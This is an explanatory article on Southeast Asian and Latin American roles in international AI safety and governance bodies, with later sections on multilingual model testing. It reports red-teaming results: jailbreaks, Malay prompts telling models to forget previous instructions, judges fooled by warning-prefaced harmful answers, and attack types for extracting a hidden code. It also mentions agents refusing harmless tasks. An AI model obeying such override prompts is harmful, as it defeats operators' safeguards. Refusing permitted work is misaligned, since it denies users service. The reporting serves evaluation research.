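# Southeast Asian and Latin American states in international AI safety and governance networks

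## The international bodies and how a state gets into them

Since November 2023, governments have set up several international bodies to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and discuss how states should govern it. Some are small technical groups whose members test AI models or review the science. Others belong to the United Nations (UN). The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking states of Latin America hold few places in the technical groups and more in the UN bodies. Much of that difference comes from how each body admits members.

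AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse, failures and loss of human control. The declaration that governments issued at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, used the term narrowly, for research on risks from systems at or beyond the state of the art, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This narrow sense centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Other people also include weaker systems, or ethics and bias. AI governance is a wider term for the laws, standards, institutions and agreements by which people direct and restrain AI.

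An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the science and technology ministry. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe it as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers. In 2024, CSIS compared the stated functions of the first institutes and found that nearly all included research, testing and published guidance, while only the European Union's AI Office also had a regulatory role.

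### What each body does

The summit series came first. It has no permanent secretariat, and each host government sets the agenda and sends the invitations. Britain held the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Safety became a smaller part of the agenda over time. Seoul added innovation and inclusiveness, and before Paris CSIS reported that safety would be one topic of five. Each summit's declaration is a political text with no legal force. The early summits matter more for what they started. At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, and the governments there commissioned a scientific report. In Seoul, a smaller group agreed to link their institutes.

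The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it in Seoul. Under its loosely worded founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, members "may" coordinate research, share resources or jointly develop evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves). The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States in the chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, a fact sheet from the American standards agency, NIST, lists the ten founders as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

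By then three of them, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, had already led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They evaluated its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its abilities in several languages. Their main lesson was that small differences in how two teams run the same test can change the result. Meta had published the model for anyone to download, so the testers didn't need special access from the company, as they would for an unreleased model.

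In December 2025 the members met again, in San Diego, where they dropped the word "safety" from the group's name and changed its emphasis. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group would concentrate on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. At least as the Americans now describe it, the group has also partly moved away from a shared mission to reduce risk. NIST (2026) promised that the US institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group.

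*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British coordinators at the AI Security Institute, sets out what members agreed on after San Diego. Evaluators should state a test's purpose beforehand, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider performance across languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Members had not agreed on how much to disclose or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide, for independent evaluators outside government.

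That guide is not binding, but it could still gain force indirectly. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that the EU's AI Office, a member of the group, had to write codes of practice for frontier developers under European law and might draw on the group's work. A state outside the group would then be affected by testing methods it had no part in choosing.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It is narrower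 than the first edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a new United Nations panel.

IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that a group of advisers convened by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 recommended the UN panel. Member states promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. In August 2025 they adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. That resolution created the panel and a second body, both limited to non-military AI.

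One of the two new bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and shorter thematic briefs. The panel covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, so its remit is broader than that of Bengio's report. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The members released a preliminary report about a week before the other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

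The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe and trustworthy systems are one of the seven themes in the resolution; others include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. Each meeting produces a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In 2027 the co-chairs must also negotiate "common understandings" among governments, to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

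None of these bodies can order a company to hand over a model or a government to change a law. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding call for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### Four ways in

**Invitation by the founders or hosts.** A state invited to a summit only has to send a minister and decide whether to sign the declaration. It can also sign after the summit, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did with the New Delhi declaration, bringing the total from 88 countries and organisations to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026).

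Joining NAAIMES requires much more. Each member sent technical experts to the San Francisco meeting from its AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. Such an office costs money every year. CSIS found in 2024 that the members' institutes typically had budgets of around $10 million and that the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts. The British institute had a much larger budget of about £50 million.

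The founders did not apply the condition strictly. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement, but when the list closed in September 2024 they took part only through the European Union, without seats of their own, as IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) noted. Kenya, which had not signed the statement, got the last place. At the time, neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would create an institute. Having an institute therefore seems to be the usual qualification for entry, but one the founders applied selectively.

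Germany has since taken the usual route. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, two years after the Seoul signature, and joint statements with Britain and France indicate that the institute is to join the international group. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it began as a "virtual" institution, with a nucleus drawn from the existing cybersecurity office and the telecoms and energy regulator. Its permanent legal form was still undecided. A government can evidently start with the staff it has, but it is not yet clear whether the other members will accept such a nucleus as sufficient.

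Membership has not changed. The same ten members appear in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the July meeting in Seoul, and there seems to have been no public announcement of an eleventh by early December. The members do not appear to have published any admission rules, and there is no application form, so for now a government that wants to join has to persuade the existing members. In 2024, CSIS suggested that they require a minimum of expertise and capacity from applicants and offer partnerships to countries that fell short. Later proposals for new tiers of membership take this idea further.

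Even with a seat, a state would not receive everything that institutes share, because some of the closest cooperation is bilateral. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, among other things. Sensitive reporting may also pass through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

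Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the *International AI Safety Report*'s Expert Advisory Panel. A state doesn't need an institute to take part, only one suitable person with the time to read a long technical draft. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries as nominators, along with the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN. Of those 29 countries, 21, including China, have no seat of their own in NAAIMES. The United States, a founder of NAAIMES, is not on the list.

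Joining the panel requires little of a state, and the role is modest. Bengio and colleagues say the panel provides only technical feedback. Its members see a consolidated draft after outside specialists have reviewed the early ones, as do a group of senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers then take up comments "where appropriate". A nominee can correct an error or point to missing evidence from their own country, but has no veto. The writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research organisations, has more say over the text, and governments do not nominate its members.

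**Selection from an open call.** Individuals applied to join the UN Scientific Panel. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and for an application in English and a short CV by 31 October 2025. Candidates also had to disclose conflicts of interest. The post is unpaid, which favours people whose employers let them do the work during paid hours. Governments could nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration", but nomination did not guarantee a place.

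There were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places on the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General Guterres then put forward a single list. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In remarks quoted by Inquirer Plus, its representative also objected to "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen.

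The selection rules help smaller countries somewhat. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the large AI powers cannot fill the panel, and the Secretary-General had to weigh geography, gender and levels of technological development. But with 40 seats for 193 member states, most countries will have no national on the panel in any given term, and a country with few established AI researchers has few potential candidates. Members act for themselves, so a state gains no vote or delegate when one of its nationals is chosen.

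**Automatic membership.** Every UN member state may attend the Global Dialogue without having an institute, putting forward a nominee or getting anyone's approval. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) promises each government "an equal seat", with developing countries as full participants rather than observers. States do have an equal right to attend and speak, but influence over a two-day meeting depends more on the preparation. The UN's six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

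Attending requires money for fares and hotels, and time from officials who know the subject. The UN General Assembly told the secretariat to manage within existing resources and left travel support for participants from developing countries to voluntary donors.

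## Which states and experts hold places

Southeast Asia has 11 states and Latin America has 19. Only six of those 30 have a seat in NAAIMES or an expert on either of the two scientific panels: Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Brazil, Chile and Mexico.

The counts below come from official lists. The AI Security Institute named the members of NAAIMES in July 2026, and Bengio and colleagues list the countries that nominated experts to the Expert Advisory Panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives the nationality of each member of the UN Scientific Panel. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund for the New Delhi declaration. For the three earlier summits, the table counts the countries that had signed when the host published the text. The table counts only countries, except that the ten members of NAAIMES include the EU.

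| Body or text | Places | Southeast Asia | Latin America | Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | 10 members | 1 (10%): Singapore | 0 | 0 |
| Expert Advisory Panel, 2026 | 29 countries | 3 (10%): Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 3 (10%): Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 0 |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | 2 (5%): Philippines, Singapore | 3 (7.5%): Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 1 (2.5%): Saint Kitts and Nevis |
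| Global Dialogue 2026, co-chairs and session co-leads | 10 people | 0 | 2 (20%): Costa Rica, El Salvador | 1 (10%): Trinidad and Tobago |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries | 3 (11%): Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 2 (7%): Brazil, Chile | 0 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries | 3 (11%): Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 2 (7%): Chile, Mexico | 0 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries | 4 (7%): Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | 4 (7%): Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | 0 |
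| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries | 5 (6%): Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore | 10 (11%): Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru | 3 (3%): Guyana, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago |
| *For comparison: UN member states* | 193 | 11 (5.7%) | 19 (9.8%) | 14 (7%) |
| *For comparison: world population* | 8.2 billion | about 8% | about 8% | under 1% |

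Neither region is especially underrepresented on the expert panels relative to its population or number of states. Southeast Asia holds two of the 40 seats on the UN Scientific Panel, and Latin America holds three. Allocating seats by population would give each region about three, while allocating them by number of states would give Southeast Asia two and Latin America four. Germany, China and the United States each have two members, as many as all of Southeast Asia. On the Expert Advisory Panel, both regions have slightly more than their share.

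NAAIMES is harder to judge. It has only ten places, so a proportional share for a region with 8% of the world's people would be less than one. Latin America's lack of a place is weak evidence of exclusion on its own. Southeast Asia's 10% share overstates the region's representation, because its one place belongs to Singapore, whose six million people are less than 1% of the region's population. The comparison with Europe is more informative, since the EU, France and Britain hold three of the ten places.

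Writers disagree on whether Singapore's seat counts as one for the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count it. They use the term for all of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which gives NAAIMES two Global South members, Singapore and Kenya. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer the term "Global Majority" and reserve it for countries with a history of socioeconomic marginalisation, among other conditions. Singapore fits that definition poorly because it is one of the richest countries in the world per head, but it belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The Global South therefore has one or two seats in NAAIMES, depending on which countries the term includes.

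The July 2026 paper by Galdon Clavell and Magaard also gives NAAIMES eleven members instead of ten and mistakenly describes the *International AI Safety Report* as the group's first report. That report has its own chair and writers, but the British institute is involved in both the report and NAAIMES, which may explain the confusion.

### Why the same countries recur

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page of July 2025 says that members of the Expert Advisory Panel represent the 30 nations invited to the Bletchley summit, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. The six regional countries on the panel were all among the 30, including Mexico, which did not sign the Bletchley declaration. Any government could find one suitable expert to nominate, but only those that Britain invited in 2023 seem to have had the chance. Nobody from Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia, Argentina, Colombia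 or Peru sits on the panel.

The open call for the UN Scientific Panel drew applicants from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but the Panel's members from the two regions come from five of the same six countries, all but Indonesia. Size and research strength are the likelier explanation here. Brazil and Mexico are the most populous countries in Latin America, and Indonesia and the Philippines are the most populous in Southeast Asia. The six together have nearly 60% of the two regions' people, so the concentration is less extreme than "six of 30" sounds. Vietnam, with about 100 million people, still has no seat in any of the three bodies.

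The number of Latin American countries signing the summit texts rose from two at Bletchley to ten at New Delhi, and the number of Southeast Asian countries rose from three to five. Singapore, Indonesia and Chile signed all four texts in the table. Other countries did not sign every text. Brazil, for example, is missing from the Seoul ministerial statement, and the Philippines from the Paris one. Only ten countries and the EU signed Seoul's separate leaders' declaration, which had the founding statement of NAAIMES attached. Singapore was the only signatory from either region.

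Six ASEAN members are absent from the New Delhi list: Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. The nine absent Latin American states are Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama, Uruguay and Venezuela. Absence from the list is weak evidence of a state's position on AI safety. The declaration covers seven subjects, from energy use to job training, and its passage on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, whose use is also voluntary. A government could sign it with no interest in frontier models, or not sign for unrelated reasons. El Salvador did not sign, but one of its diplomats co-chaired the Global Dialogue five months later.

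### The experts and their fields

The five regional members of the UN Scientific Panel have little in common professionally. Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Leslie Teo is a former chief economist of GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds. Teo now runs AI products at AI Singapore, a national programme, and leads its work on SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia.

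The three Latin Americans are computer scientists. Loreto Bravo directs the data science institute at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, and Teresa Ludermir works on neural networks and responsible AI at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico designs algorithms modelled on biological processes for problems with several conflicting goals. The one Caribbean member, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, studies data visualisation and human-computer interaction at Washington University in St. Louis.

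None of these six biographies mentions testing frontier models or research on losing control of them, though each is only one to three sentences long and may omit relevant work. Some other panellists' biographies do mention such work. Maximilian Nickel of Germany leads research at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and Qinghua Lu of Australia contributes to national and international work on AI safety. The biographies suggest that the panellists from the two regions bring expertise in general computer science, economics and disinformation, and rely on colleagues from elsewhere for the technical study of frontier risks.

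Where members work may matter as much as what they work on. Bravo, Ludermir and Teo have posts in their own countries, so their students and colleagues can benefit from what they learn. A small country is less likely to benefit in this way if its panellist has built a career abroad, as Ottley has.

Governments chose different kinds of nominees for the Expert Advisory Panel. In the July 2025 notice, Brazil nominated André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Chile nominated Raquel Pezoa, an academic at the Federico Santa María Technical University. Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of the company LobsterTel. Indonesia's nominee, Hammam Riza, heads KORIKA, an organisation for joint AI research between industry and academia. Singapore nominated an official, Denise Wong of the Infocomm Media Development Authority,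 which regulates media and telecoms. The Philippines had no nominee at that point, although Dominic Vincent Ligot had represented it on the panel for the first edition. By February 2026 it was again among the nominating countries.

Latin America also has two of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, Ludermir again and Alvaro Soto of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. None of the 24 lists an affiliation in Southeast Asia. None of the 33 people who wrote the report under Bengio lists an affiliation in either region.

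### What a seat allows its holder to do

The UK government says members of the Expert Advisory Panel are expected to give technical feedback and to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries. How well this works must depend on each nominee's job. Wong can take a finding directly to the agency that would act on it, whereas a professor or company director has to get a ministry's attention first.

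Members of the UN Scientific Panel have more say because they write the report themselves, but they can do less for their governments. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. A government therefore can't openly use a compatriot on the panel to get its position into the report.

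A country's work may also go unmentioned even when one of its nationals is on the panel. A box in the preliminary report describes how whole regions now contribute open models, which anybody can download and adapt. It names models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and mentions projects in India, Japan and South Korea "and others". It doesn't name SEA-LION, although Teo leads it, or any Latin American model. This is only one box, written in a hurry, and later reports may correct it.

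Singapore's seat in NAAIMES has produced something more tangible, a paper on how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it. It was one of three papers that members published around the July 2026 meeting in Seoul on questions the group had left open, and its question was among the hardest. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the paper advises testers to identify the relevant risks first, then build a realistic test environment and a representative set of data. It also advises them to measure how the system reached a result as well as the result itself, and to combine automatic scoring with human judgement. Canada wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when money and time are short. The papers are not binding, but the members plan to agree on further best practices, and a state that has written the group's first paper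 on a question is well placed to influence the answer.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would reply that the seat is in the wrong kind of body. They argue that AI safety institutes study what frontier models might do and have no mandate to examine the systems that governments and companies already use on people. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems across the Global South in ten years, and no fully published audit from Southeast Asia. Their two mistakes about NAAIMES don't affect this point, which is a serious one for any government deciding what to spend on. They overstate it when they write that the institutes have "no tools for AI's present", since the Singaporean paper is about testing systems as people use them, although publishing a method is much less than auditing a welfare agency's software.

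The preliminary report from the UN Scientific Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, face a more basic limit because they lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. A seat alone can't make up for that, because an official who can't judge a test result will have little to add to a discussion of how to run the test.

### The two co-chairs

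People from the two regions hold their most prominent posts at the UN. Maria Ressa serves as an individual on the UN Scientific Panel, which she co-chairs with Yoshua Bengio. Egriselda López co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in her diplomatic role as El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, alongside Estonia's Rein Tammsaar.

The panel's 40 members elected Ressa and Bengio at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Over the next three months, the two ran a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. They briefed the General Assembly on 19 June and presented the preliminary report to the press on 1 July. In a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, Ressa said that the members had written the report in about a month and a half. Ressa also said that because all of them had to agree, they had built "toward the center" and produced the minimum they shared. The need for unanimous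 agreement limited how much any chair could shape the text.

Even so, the report reflects Ressa's interests. Ressa has argued for a decade that people who can't agree on facts lose their "shared reality" and then their democracy. The report has a heading on how AI can erode shared reality, and in the briefing Ressa called the passage on information and democracy the report's strongest directional claim. Several other panellists work on related subjects, so this emphasis can't be attributed to Ressa alone.

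The post also gives Ressa a platform. When a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, both chairs answered that recommendations were not their job. Asked later about urgency, Ressa went through the measures the report describes, including outside assessment of models, incident reporting, and national and regional AI safety institutes. Ressa also credited Teo with explaining the economics to colleagues. Ressa was not speaking on behalf of the Philippines, which has no more claim on the panel's work than any other country.

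López's post came from governments. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, appointed López and Tammsaar as co-chairs. Over 248 days of preparation, by Tammsaar's count, they grouped the Assembly's seven themes into four sessions and held consultations around the world. They also set up the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations list projects that others might join. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López said the hub was meant for the people they had consulted, who wanted "more than simple speeches".

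The co-chairs also chose who would lead the sessions. They received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations for eight posts, according to their letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026). They paired a minister with someone from outside government in each session. They chose Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, for the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, alongside the head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. They chose Dominic Alexander Smith of Trinidad and Tobago for the session on capacity-building. The other two ministers came from Gabon and Spain, and none of the eight co-leads came from Southeast Asia.

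The co-lead posts were valuable because the meeting was so large that a single speech had little influence. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-leads opened the sessions and helped to set their programmes and record their outcomes.

López and Tammsaar then wrote the summary, which governments did not have to negotiate line by line. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development if countries build capacity, the persistent gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Testing frontier models is not on that list, even though one session in four was about safe AI. Capacity appears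 in the first two points, which matches what governments had asked for in their written submissions, so the co-chairs may have been reporting a preference more than creating one.

Latin American diplomats were active in the process before López took over. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation of the resolution that created both UN bodies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China and called for the fair inclusion of developing countries. El Salvador, Costa Rica and Uruguay have no seat in NAAIMES and no expert on either panel. They gained their influence through ordinary UN diplomacy, which requires capable ambassadors and a willingness to organise, but no AI laboratory. Southeast Asian governments had no comparable role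 in 2026, and Ressa, the region's most prominent figure in the UN process, doesn't represent any of them.

López's influence was temporary. López told reporters in Geneva that the work between the first Global Dialogue and the second, in New York in May 2027, would be up to the next two co-chairs. The summary and the panel's report are to serve as the basis for the second Dialogue.

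## Testing AI models in the regions' languages

Experts from the two regions can make a more lasting contribution through testing than through UN posts like López's and Ressa's, which pass to other people after a few years at most. A safety test in Khmer or Brazilian Portuguese needs people who grew up with the language and know the local laws, insults and taboos. AI companies can hire a few such people, but universities in Southeast Asia and Latin America already have many. So far, Singapore has organised most of the work on Southeast Asian languages, and the main NAAIMES exercises have included neither Spanish nor Portuguese.

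### How a multilingual test works, and where it breaks

Testers first choose which harms to test for. In a NAAIMES exercise on languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) chose five: breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. What counts as a harm can depend on the country. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the poet T. S. Eliot's copyright. The Cantonese answers were graded in Canada, where that copyright has expired, so the model had no reason to refuse.

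People within one country may also disagree. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge whether texts suited a country's traditions and regulations. The annotators split over criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, and the researchers added a third label, "sensitive", for such cases. If a government picks the annotators, a safety test could reward models for suppressing political speech.

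The next step is to adapt the prompts, because literal translation often fails. In the NAAIMES exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", so the request no longer sounded like a crime. In another prompt, the translator changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused a harmless task because it didn't recognise the word as English. Native speakers can avoid such mistakes by writing new prompts, but the prompts then differ between languages, and a difference in scores may come from the prompts instead of the model. Tasawong and colleagues dealt with this by pairing every prompt written in a Southeast Asian language with an English version.

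Testers then run the model with the same settings in each language, preferably several times, because its answers vary between runs. Models sometimes answer in the wrong language. One of the two models in the NAAIMES exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and answers to Malay prompts sometimes drifted into Indonesian or even Japanese.

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers usually have a second AI model, the "judge", grade them all, then ask native speakers to check its grades. Vij and colleagues found that judges most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one case, a model answered a Telugu prompt in English and explained step by step how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. The judge accepted the answer because it included a short section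 on ethics.

The automated judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Malay. Even in Malay, annotators noticed that the judge missed invented facts. Other researchers have had better results with the simpler question of whether an answer is safe or unsafe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 to 0.84 on this question in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *IndicSafe* (2026), which used four labels, reports an average of 0.63 across South Asian languages. An automated judge may therefore be good enough for some languages and questions, but native speakers are needed to find out which.

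The last step is to compare the results with those in English. Differences between human graders could create a false gap between languages, but Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches came from real differences in the models' answers.

### The NAAIMES exercises

NAAIMES members first jointly tested Llama 3.1, then ran a second joint test on languages and a third on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, took part in both the second and third tests. The papers on these two tests appeared in January 2026, but the AI Security Institute dates the second to February 2025, and Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to versions of both reports from mid-2025.

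Singapore led the second exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models that anyone can download, with up to about 700 prompts per language. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Malay was the only one native to Southeast Asia.

The gap between English and the other languages was modest, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models' safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. In Malay, prompts telling the model to forget its previous instructions worked notably often. But the models protected privacy less well in English than in the other languages.

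*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which had one part on cybersecurity and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the second part, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay, which left no language native to Southeast Asia. They again included neither Spanish nor Portuguese.

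One agent passed 46% of the tests on average and the other 23%, far fewer than the chat models had. These figures overstate the danger because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. Overall results were slightly better in English, but only one of the two agents showed this difference.

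The judges also did worse, disagreeing with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Agents' actions are harder to grade than chat answers, but a change in procedure may explain part of the increase in disagreement. After feedback from the second exercise, the organisers kept the judges' grades off the annotators' main sheets to make annotators less likely to follow them.

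The tests did not include Spanish or Portuguese. Vij and colleagues say they chose languages for which the institutions had native speakers and linguistic expertise. A Latin American member would presumably have provided these for Spanish or Portuguese. But the lack of such a member can't fully explain the omission, because the European Union took part and both are official EU languages.

Joining a network would not guarantee a country much control either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes the second exercise as "extractive collaboration" from Kenya's point of view. Kenyans graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but they didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. That criticism of the second exercise is fair, but it applies less to the third, for which Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks. Australia and Japan ran some of the language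 tests themselves, and France and South Korea ran their own variations on the agent tests. A country that contributes only annotators would probably have less say than one that can also run models.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore has covered many more of the region's languages through red-teaming, in which people look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it behave harmfully. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has organised two red-teaming challenges.

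The first, in late 2024, looked for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries met in Singapore, most of them specialists in language and culture rather than AI. Five of the countries belong to ASEAN: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The experts first agreed on which stereotypes mattered most in each country. The Vietnamese group, for example, chose age, because people there tend to look down on the young more than the old. The experts then asked four models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and an early version of SEA-LION) everyday questions and flagged biased answers for trained annotators to check.

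The annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged answers, and 86.1% of those took only one prompt. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases, and English prompts for the rest. This split is weak evidence of a language gap because it shows each group's share of accepted cases, not its failure rate. IMDA acknowledges that it also partly reflects how well the participants spoke each language.

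The second challenge, in January 2026, was larger and measured something closer to a failure rate. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications, such as a vending machine and a coding assistant, to make them reveal a hidden code. Each person tried the same seven in English and in one regional language. Every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste took part, and the Southeast Asian languages were Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. The applications ran on either Google's Gemma 3 27B or a version of SEA-LION built on it. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types:

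| Type of attack | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent behind wording or dialect | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Asking for the code in encoded or broken-up form | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using authority, politeness or social norms | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Burying the request in another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

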